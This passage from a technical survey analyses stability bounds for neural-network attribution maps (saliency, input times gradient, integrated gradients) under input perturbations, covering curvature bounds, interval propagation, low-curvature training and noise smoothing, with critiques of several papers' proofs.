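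In ReLU networks, the second term of H_loss is zero almost everywhere, but the first is not. A linear classifier's loss therefore has curvature even though its logits have none. This is a counterexample to Srinivas and colleagues, who argue that the loss always has less curvature than the logits, partly because the loss's second derivative with respect to a single logit is at most 0.25.

The first term has at most k − 1 nonzero singular values, or nine for CIFAR-10, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two labels, this term can change the attribution's length but not its direction. Suppose the gradients of the two logits differ by a vector m of length 10, and the predicted label has probability 0.9. The loss gradient is then −0.1m, with length 1, and the first term is 0.09mmᵀ, with singular value 9. For ε = 0.1, the Euclidean bound is 0.9,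 which Corollary 2 converts to an angle of 64 degrees, even though the attribution stays parallel to m until the input crosses a ReLU border.

Such a crossing can rotate the attribution abruptly, and H_loss at x cannot be used to predict it. Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiate log-probabilities, whose nonzero second derivatives can guide an attack but cannot be used to predict the jumps either.

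Srinivas and colleagues prefer loss gradients because logit gradients need not reflect how the model behaves. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes all their gradients and Hessians without changing any probability. Two networks that always give the same probabilities can therefore have very different bounds on their logit attributions.

### Input times gradient and integrated gradients

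The scores of input times gradient are x_i ∂f/∂x_i. The product rule gives

A = diag(∇f) + diag(x) H

For IG with baseline a, moving the input by δ moves the point at fraction t of the path by tδ. Its attribution Jacobian is therefore

A = diag(∫₀¹ ∇f dt) + diag(x − a) ∫₀¹ t H dt

with both ∇f and H evaluated at a + t(x − a). For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a black baseline, the second term is at most half the largest σ₁(H) on the path. If a user averages IG over several baselines, a variant that Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, A is the average of the separate Jacobians, and its largest singular value cannot exceed the average of theirs.

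Wang and Kong trained five networks with different robustness methods and computed bounds for them on CIFAR-10. Dividing their average L2 bounds without the label condition by ε gives largest singular values of 7.0 to 18.3 for the saliency map, 4.8 to 9.2 for input times gradient and 1.6 to 2.5 for IG. Multiplying by pixel values below 1 shrinks the rows of the Hessian, and IG also gives less weight to Hessians near the baseline. The diagonal of gradients can outweigh this reduction, as in one of the five networks, where the largest singular value is higher for input times gradient (9.2) than for the saliency map (7.9).

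Completeness prevents the singular value for IG from falling to zero unless the gradient does. Since Aᵀ1 = ∇f and the vector of ones has length √d,

σ₁(A) ≥ ‖∇f‖₂/√d

Completeness gives a similar inequality without any linear approximation: a perturbation that changes the logit by Δ must change the attribution by at least |Δ|/√d. No training method can therefore make IG perfectly stable while leaving the logit sensitive. The constraint is weak on CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, so a singular value of 2.5 is compatible with a gradient of length 139.

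### Whether IG's Jacobian is diagonal

Wang and Kong argue in their supplement that the Hessian term of IG nearly vanishes, leaving the diagonal of average gradients. They replace the integral with an average over m steps, so the Hessian at step α has the factor α/m², which shrinks faster than the factor 1/m in front of each gradient. But the sum contains m Hessians, and their factors add up to (m + 1)/(2m), or about 1/2, so taking more steps does not remove the term.

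They also argue that the second derivative of softplus, φ″, tends to zero as β grows. This is true everywhere except at zero, where φ″ tends to infinity. The area under φ″ is always 1, and a path that crosses a kink covers all of it, so the integral keeps a finite value in the ReLU limit.

Take the function ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − 0.8d), with an input of all ones and a baseline of zero. The path crosses the kink at t = 0.8. The average of each partial derivative along the path is 0.2, and the attribution Jacobian is

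A = 0.2 I + (0.8/d) 11ᵀ

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones. For d = 3,072, the diagonal entries are about 0.2003 and the others 0.00026. The off-diagonal entries would be invisible in a heat map, but in each row they add up to 0.8, four times the diagonal entry, and they raise the largest singular value from 0.2 to 1. The gradient has length √d, so this example also attains the lower limit from completeness.

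A program that calculates A from a sum over steps can miss the Hessian term entirely. With 50 steps, the sum of the features in this example rises by 61 at each step, but a softplus unit with β = 10 curves noticeably only within about 0.2 of its kink. Unless a step lands in that range, every sampled Hessian is practically zero and the program returns 0.2 I. This error can be detected with one vector-Jacobian product by comparing Aᵀ1 with ∇f(x), which should be equal by completeness. Here, each column of 0.2 I sums to 0.2, but every entry of ∇f(x) is 1.

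Neither part of the supplement's argument works, so the evidence for a nearly diagonal Jacobian comes from Wang and Kong's heat maps. The maps could look diagonal because the Hessian term is small or consists of many tiny entries, or because the steps missed it.

### Training for lower curvature

The layerwise formula suggests that lowering β or the weights would reduce the bound. Training can also penalise the Hessian directly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* tests all three methods on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Computing the whole Hessian for every training image would take too long, so the penalty is an estimate of its squared Frobenius norm, calculated from the Hessian's products with random vectors.

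To measure stability, the paper adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the input range to all 10,000 test images. It then computes the Pearson correlation between each image's saliency map before and after. These are some of the networks:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Norm of the Hessian | Correlation under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.6 | 504 | 0.34 |
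| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6 | 59 | 0.61 |
| β = 10, moderate weight decay | 88.8 | 92 | 0.49 |
| β = 10, strong weight decay | 80.4 | 5.4 | 0.66 |
| β = 10, moderate Hessian penalty | 85.7 | 21 | 0.73 |
| β = 10, strong Hessian penalty | 80.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

Strong weight decay gives a Hessian norm about a quarter of that from the moderate Hessian penalty, but its maps are less stable, probably because weight decay also shrinks the gradient. Correlation, like cosine distance, ignores a map's overall scale, so it depends on the change relative to the gradient and not on the Hessian alone. The moderate Hessian penalty does not reduce accuracy here, but random noise is a mild test.

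Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, target the quantity in the L2 bound more directly with a penalty called Smooth Surface Regularization. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper describes the penalty as minimising the largest eigenvalue of an approximate input Hessian. It leaves the other eigenvalues free, whereas a Frobenius penalty lowers them all, which also matters under an L-infinity limit. The paper reports that the method works with ReLU networks and takes less computation than adversarial training or IG-NORM, which penalises changes in IG during training.

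*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains the network to widen the gaps between feature scores rather than to reduce its curvature. With wider gaps, the same Euclidean bound guarantees the order of more pairs of scores.

Srinivas and colleagues penalise the curvature of the layers instead of computing Hessians. In their low-curvature networks (LCNNs), each softplus activation function has a trainable β, which the loss function penalises. They rescale the weight matrices and convolutions so that their largest singular value is 1, and limit how much batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, can amplify its input. They also subtract (log 2)/β from softplus so that it maps zero to zero. Without this correction, applying softplus n times to zero gives log(n + 1)/β, which grows with depth.

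Their measure of curvature is the largest singular value of the loss Hessian divided by the length of the loss gradient. Their theorem bounds this ratio by a sum over layers, but it cannot hold for layers with more than one unit. The function φ(x) + φ(−x) has a slope of zero and a second derivative of β/2 at x = 0, so the ratio is unbounded there, but the theorem gives a finite bound. The penalty they use is a simpler sum that training can minimise whether or not the theorem is true.

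The results come from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The standard network uses softplus with β = 1,000 to approximate ReLU.

| Training | Gradient length | σ₁ of the Hessian | Curvature ratio | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4 | 100 |
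| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2 | 270 |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0 | 500 |

The gradient penalty lowers the Hessian nearly eightfold, even though it contains no second derivatives. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this partly to the first term of H_loss, which depends on the square of the logit Jacobian. The gradient became 2.2 times shorter, which by itself would suggest a reduction of about 4.9 times. The LCNN penalty acts on the activations, so it mainly lowers the logit Hessians in the second term. This would explain why combining the two penalties works best. The LCNN design alone does no better than ordinary softplus with weight decay.

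Corollary 2 stops limiting the angle once the perturbation size reaches the reciprocal of the curvature ratio, where the first-order bound equals the gradient's length. With the averages in the table, that size is about 0.004 in L2 norm for the standard network and 0.04 for the combined method. So even the best of these networks is too curved for an angular guarantee at ε = 0.1, the size that Wang and Kong use for many of their bounds. In tests with random noise, Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradient's relative change was about ten times smaller in low-curvature networks.

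### The learning rate as a regulariser

Mehrpanah and colleagues lower the input curvature by training with a larger learning rate, close to the point at which training would diverge. Large steps tend to keep training out of sharply curved regions of weight space. The layers link curvature in the weights to curvature in the input, and this link is easiest to see in the first layer. If r is the gradient of the output with respect to z₁, the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights is rxᵀ, with length ‖r‖₂‖x‖₂, and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀr. Limiting the weight gradient therefore limits the input gradient, provided that the weights do not grow too much.

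Their proposition is that, to an approximation, training with a larger learning rate lowers the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. They assume that training is near convergence, that a certain ratio of activations to weights and Jacobians does not fall as the learning rate rises, and that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, which is not true for ReLU networks. They checked the ratio on a three-layer network for handwritten digits.

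The experiments are more persuasive. On Imagenette, a set of photographs with ten labels, a larger learning rate lowered the distance their attack produced between normalised attributions from 0.61 to 0.10 for ResNet50 and from 0.11 to 0.07 for ViT-B/16. Accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent for ResNet50 and from 67 to 73 per cent for ViT-B/16. Penalising the input gradient gave similar distances (0.11 and 0.08) and slightly higher accuracy, but training took about four times as long.

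However, the baseline used a deliberately cautious learning rate, so a developer who has already tuned the learning rate for accuracy may gain less. Mehrpanah and colleagues report what their attack achieved on ViT-B/16 but not the singular values of the input Hessian, so their results do not show how large a first-order bound would be for a transformer.

### Attributions of a smoothed network

If softplus replaces ReLU after training, the attribution and its bound describe a different network from the one that was trained, and the difference can be serious. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the activations of the trained ResNet50, the measured distance between attributions fell to 0.00, but accuracy fell from 77 to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten labels. For ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 67 to 59 per cent. Small errors can accumulate in a deep network. With β = 10, softplus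 exceeds ReLU by 0.07 at zero, and the gap grows to 0.39 after 50 applications in a row.

A larger β brings the smoothed network's outputs closer to the original's, but the gradients can still differ. At a kink, softplus has a slope of 1/2 for every β, while the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. If the two networks' attributions differ by at most η throughout the allowed region, adding 2η to a valid bound for the smoothed network gives a valid bound for the original. In the earlier network with one hidden layer, η is at least 0.71 for every β if the region crosses the second unit's kink, so 2η alone would be at least as large as the jump of 1.41 in the ReLU network's saliency map.

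One reply is to train with softplus from the start and use the same network for predictions, as *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* does, so that the attribution is computed on the deployed model. In that paper's experiments without weight decay, networks with β between 1 and 10 were about as accurate as the ReLU network (85.6 against 85.8 per cent). Mehrpanah and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy for ViT-B/16, from 67 to 63 per cent, while ResNet50's drop from 77 to 75 per cent was within the spread of the results. The objection applies less to vision transformers in general, because they normally use GELU, which is smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues put ReLU into theirs to measure the effect of changing the activation.

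## Bounds that hold over the whole perturbation region

Even for a function of one variable, the first-order bound can be far too low. Let f be softplus with β = 10, at the input x₁ = −0.5. The saliency map is the slope of softplus, which is 0.007 at this input. Its derivative there is 0.066, so for ε = 1 the first-order bound on the change is also 0.066. But moving x₁ to 0.5 raises the slope to 0.993, a change of 0.987, which is about 15 times the bound.

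Softplus has nearly all its curvature close to zero, so the derivative at −0.5 does not indicate how large the change can be. A bound that covers every perturbation must use the largest curvature in the region, which is β/4 = 2.5 at x₁ = 0. The change is therefore at most 2.5 × 1 = 2.5.

As β grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the first-order bound falls to zero, the true change approaches 1, and β/4 grows without limit. Bounds based on second derivatives therefore need an activation function smoother than ReLU, and a bound for a ReLU network has to be computed directly from the slopes.

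### The largest Jacobian in the region

If the attribution has no jumps, its total change is the sum of its small changes along the straight line from x to x + δ:

g(x + δ) − g(x) = ∫₀¹ A(x + tδ) δ dt

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and A(z) stretches δ by at most its largest singular value σ₁(A(z)). The ball around x contains the whole line, so

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ ε × max σ₁(A(z))

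where the maximum runs over every point z within ε of x. This is the first-order bound with the Jacobian at x replaced by the worst Jacobian in the region, and it needs no linearity assumption. Under an L-infinity limit, the same argument works with the box and the infinity-to-2 norm of A(z).

The argument fails for the saliency map of a ReLU network, because the integral misses the jumps at the borders between linear regions.

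For smooth networks, the bound is often too high because it is computed as if the curvature were at its maximum along the entire perturbation. In the softplus example, the second derivative averages 0.987 between −0.5 and 0.5, but its maximum is 2.5. The maximum is also hard to find in a real network. Computing σ₁ at many sampled points gives only a lower bound on it, so a guaranteed upper bound has to be derived from the network's structure.

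### Starting from the Jacobian at x

A variant keeps the Jacobian at x and limits how fast it can change. Suppose that the spectral norm of A(z) − A(x) is at most K‖z − x‖₂ throughout the region. At a fraction t of the way along the perturbation, σ₁ is then at most σ₁(A(x)) + Ktε. Integrating over t gives

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ σ₁(A(x)) ε + Kε²/2

The first term is the first-order bound. The second is a valid upper limit on the remainder, which Wang and Kong's correction factor lacks.

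For softplus, K is the largest third derivative, β²/(6√3), or about 9.6 at β = 10. The table gives the results at x₁ = −0.5.

| ε | First-order bound | True maximum change | Bound from A(x) and K | Bound from β/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0066 | 0.0113 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.987 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The variant is better for perturbations smaller than about 0.5, because its second term shrinks with the square of ε. For a network's saliency map, however, K depends on third derivatives of the logit. The methods that follow bound the second derivatives or the gradient itself instead.

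### Curvature bounds from the weights

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) bound the input Hessian everywhere in input space using only the network's weights. They wanted to certify predictions, so they work with the difference between two logits, but the same formulas apply to a single logit. If κ is such a bound on σ₁(H), no perturbation of length ε changes the saliency map by more than κε.

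For a network with one hidden layer, the Hessian is the sum over hidden units k of w_k φ″(z_k) r_k r_kᵀ, where z_k is the unit's input, r_k the vector of weights into it and w_k the weight out of it. With softplus, φ″ lies between 0 and β/4. Setting φ″(z_k) to β/4 for units with positive w_k and to zero for the others gives a matrix that bounds the Hessian from above. Swapping the two values gives a matrix that bounds it from below. κ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the two matrices.

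For deeper networks, the bound comes from taking the layerwise formula for the Hessian and replacing everything that depends on x by its worst case. The norm of the network Jacobian up to a layer becomes a product of weight norms and maximum slopes. The gradient from that layer to the output becomes a product of weight matrices in which every entry is positive. Computing the bound takes little time because it requires only the norms and some matrix products, once for each output.

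The bound gets looser as the network gets deeper. The product of norms assumes that each layer's most stretched direction lines up with the next layer's, and making every weight positive rules out cancellation. Singla and Feizi measured the effect on networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, trained adversarially on MNIST with and without a penalty on the bound. For each pair of labels, they compared the bound with the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any of the relevant test images. The table shows the averages over label pairs.

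| Network | Found, no penalty | Bound, no penalty | Found, with penalty | Bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, sigmoid | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 hidden layers, sigmoid | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 hidden layers, sigmoid | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| 3 hidden layers, tanh | 914 | 37,148,156 | 1.9 | 12.2 |

The true maximum is between the value found and the bound, so the bound is loose by at most the ratio of the two. In the unpenalised sigmoid networks, this ratio rises from 10 with one hidden layer to nearly 4,000 with three. At ε = 0.1, the bound on the saliency map of the last sigmoid network would be about 34,000, which is too large to be useful. The penalty reduces it to about 1.0 and lowers accuracy only from 98.2 to 97.8 per cent. In practice, the method suits networks trained with it in mind.

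Singla and Feizi require activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Their largest networks have roughly three million weights. They omitted CIFAR-10 from their comparison with other certified defences because shallow fully connected networks classify it poorly.

The bound can be tightened near a particular input if φ″ is small throughout the perturbation region. In the earlier network 2φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂) at (0.55, 0.45), with β = 10 and an L2 limit of 0.1, the first hidden unit's input stays between 0.86 and 1.14. Softplus is almost straight there, so this unit contributes almost nothing to the bound, and only the second unit can reach the peak of φ″. The bound on the change falls from 1.0 to 0.50, close to the true maximum of 0.47.

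Singla and Feizi found that such local limits raised the average radius within which they could certify the prediction from 0.50 to 0.58 for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. With the curvature penalty, it rose only from 1.57 to 1.60. A direct extension to deeper networks brought no significant improvement, because the bound there multiplies first and second derivatives from different layers.

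Constant factors can be dropped from a training penalty but not from a guarantee. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), a version of the paper by Srinivas and colleagues, proves its layerwise inequality with an extra factor for the width of each layer. The main theorem omits this factor, on the grounds that only minimising the curvature matters. Restoring the factor does not make the theorem true, because the counterexample φ(x) + φ(−x) still applies.

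### Composing the bound layer by layer

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the Hessian and ask how fast the first derivative can change. Let h(x) = u(v(x)), where v is the lower part of a network and u the upper part. Write L for the Lipschitz constant of a function and κ for the Lipschitz constant of its Jacobian, which they call the curvature constant. Their central inequality, for Euclidean distances, is

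κ_h ≤ L_u κ_v + κ_u L_v²

To derive it, write Dh for the Jacobian of h, which is the product Du(v(x)) Dv(x). Between x and another input y, this product changes by

Du(v(y)) [Dv(y) − Dv(x)] + [Du(v(y)) − Du(v(x))] Dv(x)

The first term has norm at most L_u κ_v‖y − x‖₂. In the second, the output of v moves by at most L_v‖y − x‖₂, so Du changes by at most κ_u L_v‖y − x‖₂. The factor Dv(x) has norm at most L_v, so the second term has norm at most κ_u L_v²‖y − x‖₂. Applying the inequality layer by layer gives a bound for the whole network.

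The result depends on how tight the bound on L is for each part. Multiplying the layers' norms again assumes that the directions they stretch most line up. Entesari and colleagues reduce this error by splitting the activation function into a straight line and a remainder. Softplus has slopes between 0 and 1, so it equals z/2 plus a function whose slopes lie between −1/2 and 1/2. For two weight matrices with a softplus between them, the bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ to the average of ‖W₂W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. If W₂ hardly stretches the directions that W₁ stretches most, the bound is almost halved.

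They also define an anchored constant, which fixes one of the two inputs at x. For a logit, it is the largest value over all y of

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖₂ / ‖y − x‖₂

The anchored constant times ε bounds the change in the saliency map at x, so it is more suitable here than the global constant. In the softplus example at x₁ = −0.5, the anchored constant is about 1.25, half the global one, so the bound at ε = 1 falls from 2.5 to 1.25. The true change is 0.987. To compute an anchored bound for a network, they replace one factor L_v in the inequality with the norm of Dv(x), which power iteration can estimate, and use anchored versions of κ_v, κ_u and the other L_v. Only L_u stays global. They report that anchoring significantly improved the bounds for fully connected networks of several depths trained on MNIST.

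The method assumes that the activation function never decreases and that its slope changes at a limited rate, but the function does not need a second derivative everywhere. For instance, the method applies to ELU with its parameter set to 1, where a straight line for positive inputs meets an exponential curve for negative ones with equal slope but different curvature. It does not apply to ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, or to GELU, which decreases slightly over some negative inputs.

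The approach handles convolutions and residual connections. The largest network tested is a fully connected one with six layers and 4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the computation again goes into the weight norms, which are computed once per network. Both papers compute these norms by power iteration, which does not guarantee an upper bound, and multiplying the norms across layers compounds the error.

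Entesari and colleagues do not report the curvature found at test images next to their bound, but their certificates for predictions give indirect evidence. Suppose the predicted label leads a rival by b, M is the difference between the gradients of their logits, and κ is the curvature constant of the difference between the logits. No perturbation of length ε can change the order of the two labels if

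ε‖M‖₂ + κε²/2 < b

This is the linearised margin condition from Wang and Kong's Proposition 1 plus a second term that makes it valid for curved networks. Solving for ε gives a certified radius of (√(‖M‖₂² + 2κb) − ‖M‖₂)/κ.

Entesari and colleagues trained the six-layer network with a penalty on the curvature bound. One version had an accuracy of 56.2 per cent, and they certified 47.2 per cent of the test images as correctly classified under every perturbation of L2 length up to 36/255 (about 0.14). An attack left 48.5 per cent correctly classified, so at most 1.3 per cent of the images were robust but not certified. This is a strong result for predictions, but weaker evidence that κ is accurate, because at such a small radius the term κε²/2 may be small compared with ε‖M‖₂. A bound on the saliency map is the product of κ and ε, so any error in κ changes the bound by the same proportion.

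The penalty again raised certified accuracy, from zero with standard training to 52.1 per cent at this radius in another network of the same design. Ordinary accuracy was 61.9 per cent with standard training and 62.1 per cent with the penalty.

### Extending curvature bounds to other attributions

A global curvature constant also gives a whole-region bound for IG. Let ḡ be the average gradient on the path from the baseline a to x, and ḡ′ the average on the path to x + δ. The change in the scores is

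(x + δ − a) ⊙ ḡ′ − (x − a) ⊙ ḡ = δ ⊙ ḡ + (x + δ − a) ⊙ (ḡ′ − ḡ)

At a fraction t of the way along the path, the perturbation moves the point by tδ, so the gradient there changes by at most κtε. Averaging over t shows that ‖ḡ′ − ḡ‖₂ is at most κε/2. If the baseline is black and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the change in IG is therefore at most

ε (max|ḡ_i| + κ/2)

where the maximum runs over the entries of ḡ. For input times gradient, ∇f(x) takes the place of ḡ and the second term becomes κ, since the gradient at x moves by the full κε. The anchored constant at x is enough for input times gradient. IG needs a constant for every point on its path.

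### Propagating intervals forward and backward

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, bound the gradient directly instead of its rate of change. For each score, they compute lower and upper limits that hold for every input in a box around x. Their paper appeared before Wang and Kong's, which weakens Wang and Kong's claim to be the first to attempt an upper bound.

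The calculation begins with an interval for each input feature. A layer with weight matrix W maps the midpoints of the intervals like an ordinary input and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. The activation function then maps the endpoints. After this forward pass, every hidden unit has an interval for its input, and therefore one for its slope. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 if its input interval lies above zero, 0 if the interval lies below zero, and between 0 and 1 if the interval contains zero.

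The backward pass computes the gradient with intervals in place of numbers. It starts with the weights of the chosen output, multiplies them by the slope intervals, then by the weights of the layer below, and so on down to the input. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The paper's printed recursion swaps the maximum and minimum, so an implementation must switch them back.

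The method works for ReLU because it represents the jump in slope as an interval from 0 to 1. Wicker and colleagues assume that activation functions are monotonic, but the backward pass needs the range of the slope, which can rise and fall even when the function is monotonic. Evaluating the slope only at the endpoints is enough for softplus and ReLU, but it would miss the maximum for tanh, whose slope is 0.07 at both −2 and 2 and reaches 1 between them.

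A small network shows how the intervals turn into a bound. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂)

at the origin, with β = 10 and an L-infinity limit of 0.1. Both hidden units have an input of 0 and a slope of 1/2. The first score is the sum of the slopes and the second is their difference, so the saliency map is (1, 0).

In the box, each unit's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 and its slope from 0.12 to 0.88. The first score therefore lies between 0.24 and 1.76, and the second between −0.76 and 0.76. Neither score can move by more than 0.76, so the Euclidean change is at most √(0.76² + 0.76²), or 1.08. In general, the bound is

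T = √(Σ max(upper_i − g_i, g_i − lower_i)²)

where upper_i and lower_i are the limits on score i.

The true maximum is 0.54, half the bound. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1) reaches it by moving the first unit's input to 0.2 and leaving the second at 0. No perturbation moves both inputs by 0.2, but the intervals treat them as independent, which raises the bound to 0.76. The intervals also treat the two scores as independent, although the first is highest when both slopes are high and the second is highest when one is high and the other low. This raises the bound further, to 1.08. Similar errors can occur at every layer of a deeper network.

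The table compares the interval bound with one that uses the largest Jacobian anywhere in the region.

| β | True maximum change | Interval bound | Curvature bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 7.07 |

At β = 1, the saliency map is almost linear across the box, so the curvature bound is nearly exact. At β = 100, the curvature bound multiplies the height of a very high, narrow peak by the full size of the perturbation, whereas the interval bound uses only the fact that each slope stays between 0 and 1. A user who can compute both bounds can keep the smaller one.

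### From intervals to angles

The tangent argument for angles requires T to be smaller than the length of the attribution. At β = 10, T is 1.08 and the saliency map has length 1, so the argument gives no bound for this network. The intervals still rule out a reversal of the map, because the first score is always at least 0.24.

If every vector in the box of scores is less than 90 degrees from g(x), the widest angle occurs at a corner. Here, the worst corner is (0.24, 0.76), which is 72.6 degrees from (1, 0), a cosine distance of 0.70. The true maximum angle is 31.6 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.15.

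An image has too many corners to check them all. A bound that takes less computation divides the smallest possible dot product with g(x) by the product of ‖g(x)‖₂ and the largest possible length of the new attribution. If the smallest dot product is positive, the result is a lower limit on the cosine similarity. In the example, it is 0.24/1.92, or about 0.12, which limits the angle to 83 degrees. Each term can be computed one feature at a time, but the two extremes generally occur at different corners, so the bound is looser than the one from checking every corner.

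### What intervals achieve on image classifiers

The interval calculation takes about as long as four forward passes through the network. Wicker and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks with over half a million parameters, but could not obtain useful bounds for larger networks such as VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. Their method also does not handle pooling or batch normalisation. More precise ways of propagating the ranges exist, but exact methods based on integer programming take exponentially longer.

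On standard networks, the intervals are too wide. For 100 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, whose images have 784 pixels each, the intervals around the pixels' scores averaged 10.2 in width. At least half of each interval's width lies on one side of the original score, so the average Euclidean bound must be at least √784 × 10.2/2, or about 143. With training that certifies predictions, the average width fell to 0.026, so the average Euclidean bound must be at least about 0.36. Training on the widths reduced them by roughly another factor of 100.

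That training adds the sum of the interval widths to the loss. The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the box, meaning the network is linear there. Wicker and colleagues report that accuracy on MNIST fell by about 2 per cent for every 0.01 they added to the training box. On three sets of small medical images, accuracy fell by 3 per cent for X-rays, 5 per cent for skin conditions and 20 per cent for blood cells.

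They tested whether an attacker could make the resulting networks' gradients resemble a chosen picture, such as a bright square in one corner. To find the reachable gradient nearest to this target, they set each score to the target's value if that lies in the score's interval, and to the closer endpoint otherwise. If this gradient is too far from the target, no attack can succeed. For a fully connected MNIST network, they certified this for every possible image. For the blood cells, the share of test images with a certificate rose from 0 to 73 per cent.

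These certificates rule out a few target pictures but leave many other changes possible, so they are weaker than a limit on how far the attribution can move. The paper also considers attacks without a target and sets the threshold for success at a change twice the length of the original attribution. Reversing the attribution's direction without changing its length produces a change of exactly this size, so a certificate at this threshold does not limit the angle.

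On PneumoniaMNIST, the standard network resisted most of the attacks, but the intervals could not certify its attributions. The attacks may have missed damaging perturbations, or the bound may have been too loose to rule them out.

Transformers pose a further difficulty for all these methods because self-attention multiplies several functions of the input. The second derivatives of a product such as x₁x₂x₃ grow without limit as the input grows, so a curvature constant for the whole input space may not exist. These derivatives do stay finite over a bounded box. Wicker and colleagues have a rule for multiplying two matrices of intervals, which they use to cover changes in both the weights and the input. Attention would need the same operation, but multiplying the values would also multiply the widths of the intervals.

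## Bounds for attributions averaged over random noise

The saliency map of a ReLU network can jump over an arbitrarily short step, but its average over random noise cannot. For a random noise vector η, define the smoothed attribution as

h(x) = E[g(x + η)]

where E stands for the average over η. Moving the input by a small δ hardly changes where its noisy copies lie, so the two averages mostly cover the same points. If the length of g never exceeds some number M, the few points that differ can shift the average only a little. This argument uses no derivatives of g, so it needs neither softplus nor any knowledge of the network's layers.

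SmoothGrad, a popular attribution method, averages gradients over Gaussian noise in this way. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* also proposes random smoothing, as a defence that needs no retraining. The guarantee covers only h. For the saliency map, h is the gradient of the averaged logit E[f(x + η)], not of the network's own logit.

### Uniform noise and overlapping balls

Suppose η is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius r. Then h(x) is the average of g over the ball around x, and h(x + δ) is its average over a second ball around x + δ. Where the balls overlap, both averages include the same values of g, which cancel in the difference. If s is the share of each ball that lies outside the other, each of the two remaining parts contributes at most sM, so

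‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ 2sM

A plane midway between the two centres cuts the overlap in half. Each half is a cap of one ball, containing the points more than ε/2 from that ball's centre in the direction of the other centre. The share s is therefore the probability that the component of η along δ lies between −ε/2 and ε/2.

With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, s is 5 per cent in one dimension and 99.4 per cent in 3,072 dimensions. It rises because, in high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near any given plane through its centre. The component of η along a fixed direction has a standard deviation of r/√(d + 2) and is nearly normal when d is large. Therefore s depends on ε√d/r, and r must grow with √d to keep the same guarantee.

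### Gaussian noise

Now let each feature's noise be normal with standard deviation σ. Moving x along a unit vector v leaves the values of g in place and changes only their weights in the average. The weight of the point x + η changes at a relative rate of (v·η)/σ². For any unit vector u, the component of h along u therefore changes at the rate

E[(u·g(x + η)) (v·η)] / σ²

The factor u·g is at most M in absolute value, and v·η has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π). The rate is therefore at most M√(2/π)/σ. Taking u in the direction of the total change and adding up over a path of length ε gives

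‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ M √(2/π) ε/σ

or about 0.8Mε/σ. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, prove a lemma about averaged scores between 0 and 1 that leads to the same constant.

For the one-variable function ReLU(x₁), the saliency map jumps from 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0. With σ = 0.5, moving x₁ from −0.05 to 0.05 changes the smoothed map by 0.08, and the bound is 0.16. The bound is twice as large because it allows scores from −1 to 1, while this map's scores are all between 0 and 1.

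The Gaussian bound does not include the dimension d, because σ measures the noise on each feature. The length of the whole noise vector is about σ√d, so noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius σ√d gives nearly the same guarantee.

### An angular bound and its correction

In 2024, Wang and Kong used uniform noise to bound the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed versions of h. With a = 2sM for the largest possible shift and h short for h(x), they claim that

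cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≥ ‖h‖₂ / √(‖h‖₂² + a²)

The right-hand side is the cosine of the angle between h and the vector obtained by shifting h a distance a at right angles to itself. But a shift of the same length that also shortens h can turn it further, by the tangent argument for Euclidean bounds.

A reader can check the minimisation in their proof. Let c be the length of h and θ the angle between h and the shift. The cosine similarity after the shift is

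(c + a cos θ) / √(c² + a² + 2ac cos θ)

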